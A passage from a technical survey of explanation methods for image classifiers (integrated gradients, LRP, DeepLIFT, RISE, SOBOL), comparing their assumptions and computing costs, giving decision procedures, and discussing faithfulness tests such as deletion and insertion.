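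The attributions depend on the path. For example, if the score is the smaller of two pixel values, 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0, integrated gradients give the first pixel all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each pixel half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective", but argue that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable pixels equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. None of these results implies that the images on the path are realistic. Guided IG and Blur IG, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, replace the straight line with other paths.

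Integrated gradients are most useful when the evidence is finer than a superpixel or a Grad-CAM cell. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions received positive values and the interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network was responding to the boundaries. A region method that treated a whole lesion as one unit would have given the edge and interior a single value. Integrated gradients also suit an analyst who needs pixel values that sum to the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline, when running Kernel SHAP on thousands of units would take too much computation.

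### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the target score among the pixels instead of measuring how the score changes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the score at the output, usually the logit, and passes it back one layer at a time until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. The guiding principle, conservation, is that the relevances in each layer add up to the score.

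For a neuron j with relevance Rⱼ, the ε-rule gives each neuron i that feeds it

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each.

Suppose three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −4 to a neuron, for a total of 4, and the neuron has a relevance of 2 to pass back.

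| Rule | Input contributing 6 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| ε = 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| Positive contributions only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

The ε keeps the division stable when contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution were −7.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the first input would receive a relevance of 120 without ε, but 10.9 with ε = 1. The ε also makes some relevance disappear at each layer. The z⁺-rule in the last row keeps the total relevance but removes all evidence against the class.

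The choice of LRP rules determines much of the map. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the final classification layers and a different rule in the convolutional ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, using the ε-rule throughout a rectifier network without bias terms gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, which is a much simpler calculation. A report should therefore list the rule for each group of layers.

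Two networks that always return the same scores can also receive different LRP maps. Suppose one network adds two non-negative pixels directly, and another computes (2x₁ + x₂) − x₁, which is the same sum. If both pixels are 1, the z⁺-rule assigns each pixel a relevance of 1 in the first network, but 1.33 and 0.67 in the second, because the rule ignores the subtraction. Plain and integrated gradients don't have this problem, since they depend only on how the output responds to the input.

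This matters for batch normalisation, which most modern convolutional networks contain. After training, a batch normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another, so an analyst can merge it into the neighbouring convolution without changing any score. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that an analyst can instead replace the layer with a small convolution, and that relevance may then spread differently.

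A layer without a rule stops the calculation, because the layers before it receive no relevance to pass on. Rules for convolutions and rectifiers don't cover the attention layers of a transformer. AttnLRP adds rules for attention, but Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of seven transformer variants (ViT-B/16) in their 2026 benchmark. The analyst should first check the list of supported layers, then confirm that the pixel relevances add up to roughly the target score.

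LRP is preferable to Grad-CAM when an analyst needs signed, pixel-level evidence from a conventional convolutional network, and it takes only one backward pass. Integrated gradients are safer for a network with unusual layers because they require only ordinary gradients.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it explains the difference between the score and the score of a reference image. For a rectifier or another function with one input, its Rescale rule replaces the gradient with

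m = Δy / Δx,

where Δx and Δy are the changes in the function's input and output from their reference values. For a linear layer, m is the ordinary weight. DeepLIFT combines these multipliers into pixel attributions in the same way as Deep SHAP.

In the one-pixel example, moving x from 0 to 2 changes the rectifier's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The rectifier's multiplier is therefore −1/−2, or 0.5. The subtractions before and after it each contribute a factor of −1, so the multiplier for x is also 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2, or 1. With one backward pass, DeepLIFT gives the same attribution as integrated gradients.

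The following table compares the methods on this function, using a baseline of 0, a very small ε for LRP and a σ of 0.4 for SmoothGrad.

| Quantity | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5 | 1 |

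Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP and DeepLIFT avoid flat regions by using a baseline, but LRP's ε-rule uses no reference image. At x = 2 the rectifier's output is 0, so the ε-rule passes no relevance to it.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in its scores. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives the example of a rectifier that switches on when its input exceeds 10. Just above 10, the output has barely risen, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives the input a score slightly above 10 and the bias a score of −10. DeepLIFT gives the input a score equal to the small rise in the output.

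DeepLIFT's characteristic failure is that its map depends on how the network's calculation is broken into steps, so two networks with identical outputs can get different maps. LRP has the same problem, and both methods need a rule for every layer. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller pixel when the score is the minimum of two pixels. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately to get closer to Shapley values. The reference image matters as much as it does for integrated gradients. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes Deep SHAP as DeepLIFT averaged over several references. DeepLIFT is a good choice over integrated gradients when the network has only supported layers and there are too many images to compute dozens of gradients for each.

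### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs no gradients. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score an image under thousands of random masks, then average the masks, giving more weight to those that produced high scores. The value of pixel λ is

R(λ) = [1 / (E[M] · N)] Σ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(λ),

where N is the number of masks, Mₖ(λ) is the visibility of the pixel in mask k, E[M] is its average visibility, and I ⊙ Mₖ is the image multiplied by the mask, which turns hidden areas black. If the masks were strictly on or off, R(λ) would be the average score when the pixel is visible.

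For a 224 by 224 image, RISE starts with a 7 by 7 grid and keeps each cell visible with probability 0.5. It enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and crops a 224 by 224 piece at a random offset. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges in the masked image, and the random offset varies where the cell borders fall. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

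On the three-region face, with on-or-off masks, RISE gives the mouth 0.80, the eyes 0.75 and the background 0.575. The background never affects the score, but it gets the average score over all the masks. Subtracting that average from each value leaves 0.225, 0.175 and 0. Doubling these gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0, the coefficients of LIME with a very wide kernel. RISE is closely related to LIME on a shifting grid, without the regression. Its raw values don't satisfy completeness, and only the differences between pixels are meaningful.

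Sampling noise is the main weakness of RISE. A cell's visibility count over 8,000 masks varies by about 1.1%, which alone shifts the cell's value by about 0.006 if the average score is 0.5. By comparison, a score rise of 0.80 spread over 49 cells would lift each one only about 0.008 above the average. Dividing by each pixel's actual total visibility, instead of its expected total, removes this part of the noise. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially with objects of varying sizes, and show cases where bright background patches remained.

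The RISE paper reports better insertion and deletion scores for RISE than for LIME or Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, insertion was 0.727 for RISE, 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, but RISE used 8,000 masks and LIME only 1,000. The comparison shows that RISE can work well without access to the network's internals, but not that it makes better use of each query than LIME.

RISE is a reasonable alternative to LIME for a model you can only query, when superpixels cut through the relevant features or merge them with something else. In one photograph of a flock of sheep, RISE showed that a ResNet-50 had reported a cow because of the one black sheep. RISE is unsuitable for fine texture because its cells are about as large as Grad-CAM's. Its 8,000 queries may also be too many for a slow or paid service.

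### SOBOL

The SOBOL method asks how much of the variation in the score comes from each region when all the regions change at random. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted it from a technique that engineers use to study physical models. The value of region i is its total Sobol index,

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all regions except i)] / Var(f).

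The numerator is the variation that would remain, on average, if every other region were fixed.

Fel and colleagues divide the image into 11 by 11 cells and draw two sets of 32 masks from a sequence designed to cover the possibilities evenly. Each mask fades the cells towards black by different amounts. For each of the 121 cells, they copy the first set and replace only that cell's values with those from the second. Comparing the scores before and after the replacement gives the cell's index. This takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 queries in total.

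With on-or-off masks, the face has total indices of 0.65 for the mouth, 0.42 for the eyes and 0 for the background. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction between the mouth and the eyes counts toward both. The mouth's first-order index, which leaves out interactions, is 0.58. The gap of about 0.06 shows that the mouth's effect depends on whether the eyes are visible, which neither RISE nor a LIME coefficient reveals.

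The indices are never negative, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version, which hides each cell in turn and gives its index the sign of the resulting drop in score. They recommend it for photographs with several kinds of object. But hiding a fully redundant region doesn't change the score, so the region has no sign and vanishes from the signed map. The analyst should therefore keep both maps.

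SOBOL's maps stabilize faster than RISE's. Fel and colleagues used 7 by 7 masks on an EfficientNet and compared each method's maps from 7,000 queries with its own maps from 10,000. The rank correlation was 0.97 for SOBOL and 0.73 for RISE, so at RISE's usual budget, much of the pixel ranking may still depend on which random masks were drawn. These correlations are evidence of stability, not accuracy, because each method was compared only with itself. On a ResNet-50, SOBOL took 6.4 seconds per image and RISE took 13.2.

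SOBOL is therefore the better choice when the model can only be queried, regions probably interact, and the analyst can run a few thousand queries. LIME may still be better when superpixels match the image well. In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) tested five methods by attacking the regions each ranked highest. SOBOL came second to LIME in eight of twelve comparisons and beat RISE in all of them.

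## Choosing a method by assumptions, output and computing cost

Two maps of the same face can differ because the methods that produced them measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which map is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. In practice, access to the network, the size of the visual evidence and the time available each rule out several methods, so an analyst rarely has a free choice.

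### The methods side by side

The pass counts in this table are for one 224 by 224 image at typical settings. F stands for a forward pass and B for a backward pass.

| Method | Access | What stands for absence | Units | Sign | Completeness | Random | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Scores | One fill, with the rest of the image visible | Sliding patches | Signed | No | No | 4,357 F |
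| LIME | Scores | Mean colour, with about half the image hidden | About 60 superpixels | Signed | No | Yes | 1,000 F |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores | A fill or background images, with few or most regions hidden | About 50 superpixels | Signed | Yes | Yes | 1,024 F for each background |
| Partition SHAP | Scores | Usually one fill | Rectangles | Signed | Yes | No | 2,730 F for 64 blocks |
| Gradient SHAP | Pixel gradients | Background images, blended with the original | Pixels | Signed | On average | Yes | One F and B per draw |
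| Grad-CAM | One layer's activations and gradients | No fill | 7 by 7 cells | Positive by default | No | No | 1 F and a short B |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel gradients | One baseline image, blended with the original | Pixels | Signed | Yes, with enough steps | No | 20 to 300 F and B |
| Relevance propagation | Every layer, with a rule for each | No fill | Pixels | Depends on the rule | Approximate, to the whole score | No | 1 F and 1 B |
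| RISE | Scores | Black, with about half the image hidden | Cells of a shifting 7 by 7 grid | Positive | No | Yes | 8,000 F |

The column on absence shows which altered images the classifier has to score. Occlusion's images stay closest to the original, but a detector that reacts to the edges of a grey patch can distort the results of any method that hides regions. Grad-CAM and relevance propagation score only the original image, so a poor choice of fill for hidden regions cannot affect them, but they rely on assumptions about the network's structure.

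LIME's units are hardly smaller than Grad-CAM's. Sixty superpixels on a 224-pixel picture average 836 pixels, and a Grad-CAM cell covers 1,024. LIME's advantage is that superpixel boundaries can follow the outline of a mouth. Only the pixel methods have units small enough for a blending seam a few pixels wide.

Access to the network doesn't guarantee that every method will run on it. Nishankar and colleagues tried the standard relevance propagation in Captum, a widely used PyTorch package, and found that it didn't support at least one component of each of the eight networks they tested, including a ResNet-50. *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023), a study of crack detection, notes that relevance propagation may be unusable on classifiers with skip connections and suggests averaging DeepLIFT over several baselines for them. Other packages have more propagation rules,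 so an analyst should test the package on the actual network before planning to use relevance propagation.

### Deriving the cost from passes

If one forward pass takes time F, occlusion with P patch positions takes (P + 1)F, including one pass for the original image. LIME and RISE each take NF with N masks. Kernel SHAP takes MKF with M masks and K background images.

For a convolution, computing the gradient with respect to the layer's input takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass, and computing the gradient with respect to the weights takes about as many again. An explanation needs only the input gradient, so a gradient at the pixels takes about 2F of computation, including the forward pass, or about 3F if the analyst leaves weight gradients switched on. Integrated gradients with m steps takes about 2mF.

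Grad-CAM takes less computation than this. *FAME* (2026) points out that Grad-CAM's backward pass goes back only to the activation map. On a ResNet-50 with the usual target layer, the pass covers only the final linear layer and the pooling step, so the total computation for an explanation is little more than F.

Published timings mostly follow these counts. In *DeepCSHAP* (2024), integrated gradients with five steps took 302 milliseconds on radar images, and a single gradient took about 57. In *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (2019), LIME took 1.0 second with 50 samples and 1.5 seconds with 75 on a network that classifies 16-frame video clips. At that rate, 1,000 samples would take 20 seconds.

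Computing time also grows with the size of the network. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compared a ResNet-18 with the much deeper ResNet-101 on 224×224-pixel images. Both occlusion and RISE took about 3.5 times as long on the deeper network, rising from 36.4 to 122.8 seconds per image for occlusion and from 2.8 to 10.3 for RISE. In the same paper, SHAP took only 2.6 times as long on a 256×256-pixel image as on a 32×32-pixel one, which has 64 times fewer pixels. These figures don't support the paper's description of SHAP's time as growing exponentially with the number of pixels. When SHAP is estimated by sampling, the analyst chooses how many masks to draw.

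According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), methods with the same order-of-growth formula can need very different amounts of computation because their typical sample counts differ. Producing the masked images also takes time. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), plain LIME was faster than two versions that fill the hidden regions with an inpainter.

### What the 2026 benchmark measured

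Nishankar and colleagues timed 13 methods on one GPU, using 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, and averaged the times over eight networks. Seven of the networks contain transformer components, so the averages are only a rough guide to how long the methods take on a convolutional network.

We can check whether the timings are plausible by comparing them with the pass counts. The ResNet-50 timings from Fel and colleagues work out at about 1.6 milliseconds a pass for SOBOL, and the same for RISE if it used its usual 8,000 masks. The predictions below use that rate and the typical budgets, although the benchmark may have used different budgets.

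| Method | Assumed budget | Passes, in F | Predicted time | Measured time | 10,000 images at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One image | 1 | 0.002 s | 26.5 ms | 4.4 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 50 steps | 100 | 0.16 s | 480 ms | 1.3 hours |
| RISE | 8,000 masks | 8,000 | 13 s | 670 ms | 1.9 hours |
| LIME | 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1.6 s | 1,488 ms | 4.1 hours |
| Occlusion | 4,356 positions | 4,357 | 7.0 s | 11,011 ms | 30.6 hours |

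LIME and occlusion took about as long as predicted, but RISE took about a twentieth of its predicted time. At 1.6 milliseconds a pass, about 420 masks could be processed in 670 milliseconds. Nishankar and colleagues do not state how many samples they used for RISE, LIME, occlusion or SmoothGrad. A faster GPU could explain part of the gap, but it is more likely that they used far fewer masks. A RISE run with 8,000 masks will probably take several seconds per image.

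Grad-CAM, by contrast, takes more than ten times as long as predicted. A single image leaves most of a GPU idle, so the fixed overhead of starting each layer's calculation takes up most of the running time. The 1.6-millisecond rate came from methods that can send many masked images through the network together.

The same overhead probably explains the oddest result in the benchmark. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies, yet it took 20.9 milliseconds, compared with 31.9 for one plain gradient. Two other results show that the fast timings are unreliable at this level of detail. Multiplying the gradient by the input needs the same gradient plus one multiplication, yet it took 22.1 milliseconds, less than the gradient alone. VarGrad uses the same kind of noisy gradients as SmoothGrad but took almost twice as long. Slow first runs, or a timer that stops before the GPU has finished,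 could produce differences of this size.

The benchmark therefore supports an estimate of tens of milliseconds for all of these methods, but not a ranking among them. It also reports that occlusion takes about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad. Occlusion takes 345 times as long as the plain gradient.

*FastSHAP* (2021) reports running times in the order expected from the pass counts. On Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs, its figures work out to 18 milliseconds per image for Grad-CAM, 55 for integrated gradients and 63 for SmoothGrad. An analyst who needs a reliable figure should time the actual network after a few warm-up images, let the GPU finish before stopping the clock, and record the batch size and sampling budget.

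### Kernel SHAP, and LIME in ten minutes

The benchmark includes Gradient SHAP, at 32.7 milliseconds, but omits Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP timings in other papers vary widely. Prabhakaran and colleagues report 0.82 seconds per ImageNet photograph, averaged over three networks, with 50 superpixels. *SSplain* (2025) reports 29.6 seconds for retinal photographs and 0.23 seconds for small images of handwritten digits. In *FastSHAP*, 1,000 Imagenette photographs took 1,089.5 minutes, or about 65 seconds each.

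On ordinary photographs, the slowest of these timings is about 80 times the fastest. Differences in hardware alone are unlikely to explain that, but the number of model passes easily could. At 1.6 milliseconds a pass, 1,024 masks would take 1.6 seconds with a single fill and 82 seconds with 50 background images. At the two measured rates, 10,000 photographs would take 2.3 hours or 7.6 days, so Kernel SHAP is slow only with some settings.

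LIME's published times vary as much. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported about ten minutes per explanation for Google's Inception image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 69 days. The 2026 figure is about 400 times faster. They also reported under three seconds for explaining a random forest with 5,000 samples on a laptop, without a GPU or parallel processing. If the Inception run also used 5,000 samples, each sample took 0.12 seconds, which is plausible for a laptop processor. The ten-minute figure is out of date for anyone with a modern GPU, but explanations may still take that long without one.

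Other recent figures fall in between. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which used satellite images, reports 28.6 seconds for LIME and 0.38 seconds for relevance propagation. *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) reports 50.5 seconds for LIME and 0.29 seconds for Grad-CAM. That Grad-CAM time is unusually high compared with three other measurements, made on ordinary photographs, which range from 18 to 28 milliseconds and include the 28 milliseconds in *Fusion-CAM* (2026). Grad-CAM times are easier to compare between papers than LIME times because Grad-CAM has no number of samples to set.

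### Memory, batching and paid queries

Masked images and the steps of integrated gradients can be computed independently, so a GPU can process them in large batches. *FAME* ran its methods one image at a time to keep its comparison fair, and notes that a batched version would be faster. Screening 10,000 images with Grad-CAM in batches should take well under 4.4 minutes.

Memory limits the batch size. A method that needs only scores can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Computing gradients at the pixels requires keeping every layer's output until the backward pass reaches it. The convolutions of a ResNet-50 produce about 11 million values for one 224×224-pixel image, or 44 megabytes at four bytes a value. Running 50 steps of integrated gradients together would therefore need at least 2.2 gigabytes. Splitting the steps into batches of ten gives the same attributions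 with a fifth of the memory.

RISE can also run out of memory, because 8,000 full-size masked colour images occupy 4.8 gigabytes before the network processes any of them. The software should therefore create and score the images in batches.

When the classifier is a remote service, batching may save time but doesn't reduce the number of queries. At a hypothetical price of one cent a query, LIME would cost $10 an image, occlusion $43.57 and RISE $80. Explaining 10,000 images with LIME would cost $100,000. A limit on the request rate can matter as much as the price. At ten queries a second, RISE would need more than 13 minutes for one image.

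Remote scores also contain errors, because many services recompress uploaded images or round the scores they return. Rounding to two decimal places can hide a drop of 0.004 from occlusion. Rounding affects LIME and RISE less, because the errors tend to cancel out over many random masks. An analyst should submit the original image several times before buying a full run. If the score changes between identical submissions, no map can detect effects smaller than that variation.

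### A decision procedure

1. Write down the question and the target score. If the question is what would happen without the mouth, hide the mouth and measure the drop. For sharing the whole score among regions that overlap in their evidence, use Shapley values. Plain gradients show which tiny changes would move the score.
2. List the available access. With scores alone, the choice is between occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP and RISE. With gradients, add integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP. Grad-CAM also needs a suitable layer, and relevance propagation needs a rule for every layer.
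3. Compare the smallest feature that matters with the size of the units. A feature much narrower than 32 pixels rules out last-layer Grad-CAM and RISE on a 7 by 7 grid. Superpixels remain an option only if their boundaries separate the feature from its surroundings.
4. Score the fills. If a completely filled image gets a high score, or filling a harmless region changes the score sharply, try other fills. If none behaves well, prefer a method that uses no fill.
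5. Multiply the number of images by the passes per image and the time per pass, then by the number of repeats. Ten seeds and two fills turn a LIME run of 1,000 queries into 20,000.
6. Count the regions. With n regions there are 2ⁿ masks, so ten regions need only 1,024. Scoring every mask gives exact Shapley values and removes the sampling error, often for no more than the price of a sampled run.
7. Take the cheapest method left, and keep a second one that treats absence differently as a check.

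The order of the steps matters because steps 2 to 4 need at most a few dozen queries and can rule out a method before a full run.

### A vendor's detector that can only be queried

Suppose an analyst can only upload images to a vendor's detector and read the probability of "manipulated" it returns. The analyst wants to know which parts of one face raised that probability, but can't use any method that needs gradients or activations, because the detector doesn't return them.

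In this case, the analyst can improve on a default LIME run by drawing eight regions by hand: the two eyes, the nose, the mouth, the remaining skin, the hair, the clothing and the background. Eight regions allow only 256 masks, few enough to test them all. The scores give exact Shapley values for the chosen regions and fill, each region's occlusion value, and the overlap between any two regions' effects. Repeating the process with a second fill brings the total to 512 queries, about half as many as a default LIME run.

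The detector may still classify the fill itself as manipulation. To test this, the analyst can take 20 photographs known to be genuine and cover the same eight regions, one at a time, with each fill in turn. This takes 340 queries, including one for each unaltered photograph. If covering the mouth with one of the fills regularly raises the scores of genuine faces, the mouth's value in the contested face is unreliable with that fill.

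Hand-drawn regions can miss something the analyst did not expect, such as a watermark in a corner of the background. If the background gets substantial credit, the analyst can divide it into smaller regions and test those. LIME with several seeds is the better starting point when the analyst does not know which regions to draw.

### An in-house network screened in real time

A company runs its own ResNet-50 on video at 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. Operators want to see where in the frame the evidence for an alarm is. A separate Grad-CAM run would take 26.5 milliseconds, which is most of that time, and RISE, LIME and occlusion are far too slow.

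On this network, the map needs no separate run because the classifier's forward pass already produces the 2,048 feature maps. For a logit at the last layer, plain CAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM up to a constant factor. Combining the feature maps with the class weights takes about 100,000 multiplications, versus roughly 4 billion for the forward pass. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) tested using one forward pass for both the classification and the map. Total times were about 43 to 45 milliseconds, and turning the map into a binary outline added at most 0.011 milliseconds.

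The map is still only 7 by 7 cells. The company can save the frames that raise an alarm and run integrated gradients on them later, when half a second per image is acceptable. If the network ended in a linear-attention transformer, the company would first need to run the hiding test described for Grad-CAM on the real-time map, because maps from such networks can highlight the wrong part of the image.

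A trained explainer such as FastSHAP could provide region values in real time. In *FastSHAP*, explaining each Imagenette photograph took about 2.4 milliseconds after 146 minutes of training. Even counting training, FastSHAP takes less total time than the Kernel SHAP run in the same experiment after about 135 photographs. On the small CIFAR-10 images, where training took longer and Kernel SHAP was faster, this takes about 1,530 images. Operators who only need a rough location need neither FastSHAP's training nor Kernel SHAP's longer computation for each image.

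The same change of method can speed up screening. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) describes a system that explains a prostate cancer classifier's output on microscope slides. Replacing occlusion with HiResCAM cut the time for 87 slides from 3.3 days to two hours, or from about 55 minutes per slide to less than a minute and a half.

### One contested image and several hours

When an analyst has a single image and full access to the network, speed is not a reason to choose one method over another. At 1.6 milliseconds per forward pass, the network can run 2.25 million passes in an hour. The analyst can use them to reduce sampling error and try different assumptions.

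If the dispute is whether the detector relied on the mouth, the analyst should start by hiding the mouth with several fills and recording how much the score drops with each. This takes only a few passes and answers the question more directly than any map. Next, the analyst can divide the picture into 20 regions, which gives 1,048,576 masks. Scoring them all takes about 28 minutes per fill, so two fills take just under an hour. The resulting Shapley values are exact for those regions and fills, and the same scores show whether the mouth and the eyes carry overlapping evidence.

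Region-level explanations cannot show whether the network responded to a thin seam along the lips. Integrated gradients with 300 steps and three baselines take about as much computation as 1,800 forward passes, or three seconds. If the attributions concentrate along the seam with every baseline, the analyst can blend out just the seam and score the image again. Relevance propagation needs no baseline, so it is worth adding if the package supports every layer of the network.

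The analyst should fix the regions, fills and baselines before seeing any results. With millions of passes available, they could easily keep changing the settings until a map supported the answer they expected.

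## Testing whether a map reflects the classifier

Researchers can't directly observe which parts of a photograph a trained network used, so they test what should follow if an explanation map is faithful. Hiding the regions the map ranks highest should change the network's score for the predicted class. The map should change when the network's weights are scrambled, and if the network is known to rely on one feature, the map should highlight that feature. Each test can fail for reasons unrelated to the map, and an uninformative map can pass some of them.

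### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes the highest-ranked regions first and records the target score after each step. The deletion score is the mean area under the resulting curve. A low area is good, because the target score should fall early if the map highlights what the classifier relied on. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a high area is good.

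The three-region face gives these deletion results.

| Removal order | Detector's scores | Mean area |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth, eyes, background | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Eyes, mouth, background | 0.90, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Background, eyes, mouth | 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average of all six orders | | 0.57 |

In the first row, the average heights of the three steps are 0.75, 0.35 and 0.10, which have a mean of 0.40. A random order averages 0.57, so a useful map has to score below 0.57.

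Occlusion, LIME and SHAP give the mouth different values (0.30, 0.369 and 0.45 respectively), but all three rank the mouth first, the eyes second and the background last, so they get the same deletion score of 0.40. A map that gave the mouth 0.99 and the eyes 0.01 would also score 0.40. A good deletion score is therefore evidence for the order of the regions but not for the size of their values.

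Deletion tests whether the classifier's score stays high without the top-ranked regions, and insertion tests whether those regions alone are enough to produce a high score. The two tests also usually fill missing regions differently. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the standard practice of setting deleted regions to zero and inserting regions into a blurred copy of the image.

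Sometimes no single ranking can give the best set of regions at every size. Suppose region A scores 0.5 alone, while B and C score 0.9 together and 0 separately. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can give the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one.

Tests on real photographs also need a random control. Agarwal and Nguyen measured deletion on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Random maps scored 0.208, occlusion 0.200 and LIME 0.136. On photographs of scenes, occlusion scored 0.256, worse than the 0.215 for random maps. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, reports insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925 for two CAM methods. These are only slightly above the 0.902 for a random order, which scored so high because leaves fill most of each picture.

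### When the two scores disagree

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 existing methods on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. The last column shows each method's average rank across ten faithfulness metrics, in a ranking that also includes the paper's own method.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 10 samples | 0.562 | 0.169 | 8.5 |
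| Occlusion | 0.507 | 0.285 | 10.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.450 | 0.096 | 4.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 10 samples | 0.435 | 0.164 | 8.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.368 | 0.078 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.367 | 0.088 | 7.0 |

Among the 14 methods, LIME came first on insertion and eleventh on deletion, while Grad-CAM came eleventh on insertion and second on deletion. Someone who reported only one of these tests could make either method look much better than the other. The comparison is weak evidence of how LIME or Kernel SHAP performs at normal settings, because ten masks are far too few to estimate the effects of 50 regions.

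The average rank is also less informative than ten metrics would suggest, because it counts nearly the same result twice. Deletion averages the score that remains during removal, and region perturbation averages the drop in score during the same kind of removal. The two should add up to roughly the average original score, and their sum is between 0.741 and 0.744 for all 14 methods.

DeepFaith, a network trained to produce explanations, has the best average rank, at 3.3. Its two scores add up to 0.783, which suggests they come from a different set of images. The appendix also gives identical numbers for a retinal-scan task and a photograph task that use different networks, so the numbers for at least one of those tasks are wrong.

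DeepFaith learned from maps that had done well on the same ten metrics. Møller and colleagues go further and train their explainer to maximise the area under the insertion curve. High scores on those metrics then show that the training worked, so independent tests are stronger evidence that a map reflects the classifier. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which also optimises these curves, adds other metrics and a segmentation benchmark for this reason.

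Tests called "deletion" don't all remove pixels in the same order. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the *least* relevant pixels first, stops at 90% and treats a larger area under the curve as better. A single area score can also hide changes in which method is ahead. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), occlusion had the steeper curves at first, but the proposed method overtook it after about 20% of the pixels and had the better area overall. The start of the curve is more useful than the total area to an analyst who cares about the few most important regions.

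### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation takes the size of the map's values into account. It hides a random set of pixels, adds up the map's values for that set, and records how far the score drops. After repeating this for many sets, it computes the correlation between the sums and the drops. A result of 1 means they rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The three-region face is small enough to test every set of one or two regions.

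| Method | One region hidden at a time | Two regions hidden at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| LIME | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| SHAP | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Which method does best depends on how many regions the test hides. Occlusion is perfect when the test hides one region, because it measures exactly how much the classifier's score drops when that region is hidden. When the test hides two regions, SHAP does better because its values include the evidence that the mouth and eyes share.

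Nishankar and colleagues found that the differences are far harder to detect on photographs, in the August 2026 benchmark that also supplied the timings in the previous section. They used all 13 methods to explain the class that each of eight networks predicted for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

The benchmark's correlation test hid 20 random sets of 224 pixels, one set at a time, each covering less than half a percent of the image. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The benchmark's results for individual images varied by a similar amount, 0.22 to 0.25, so a score for one image is almost entirely noise.

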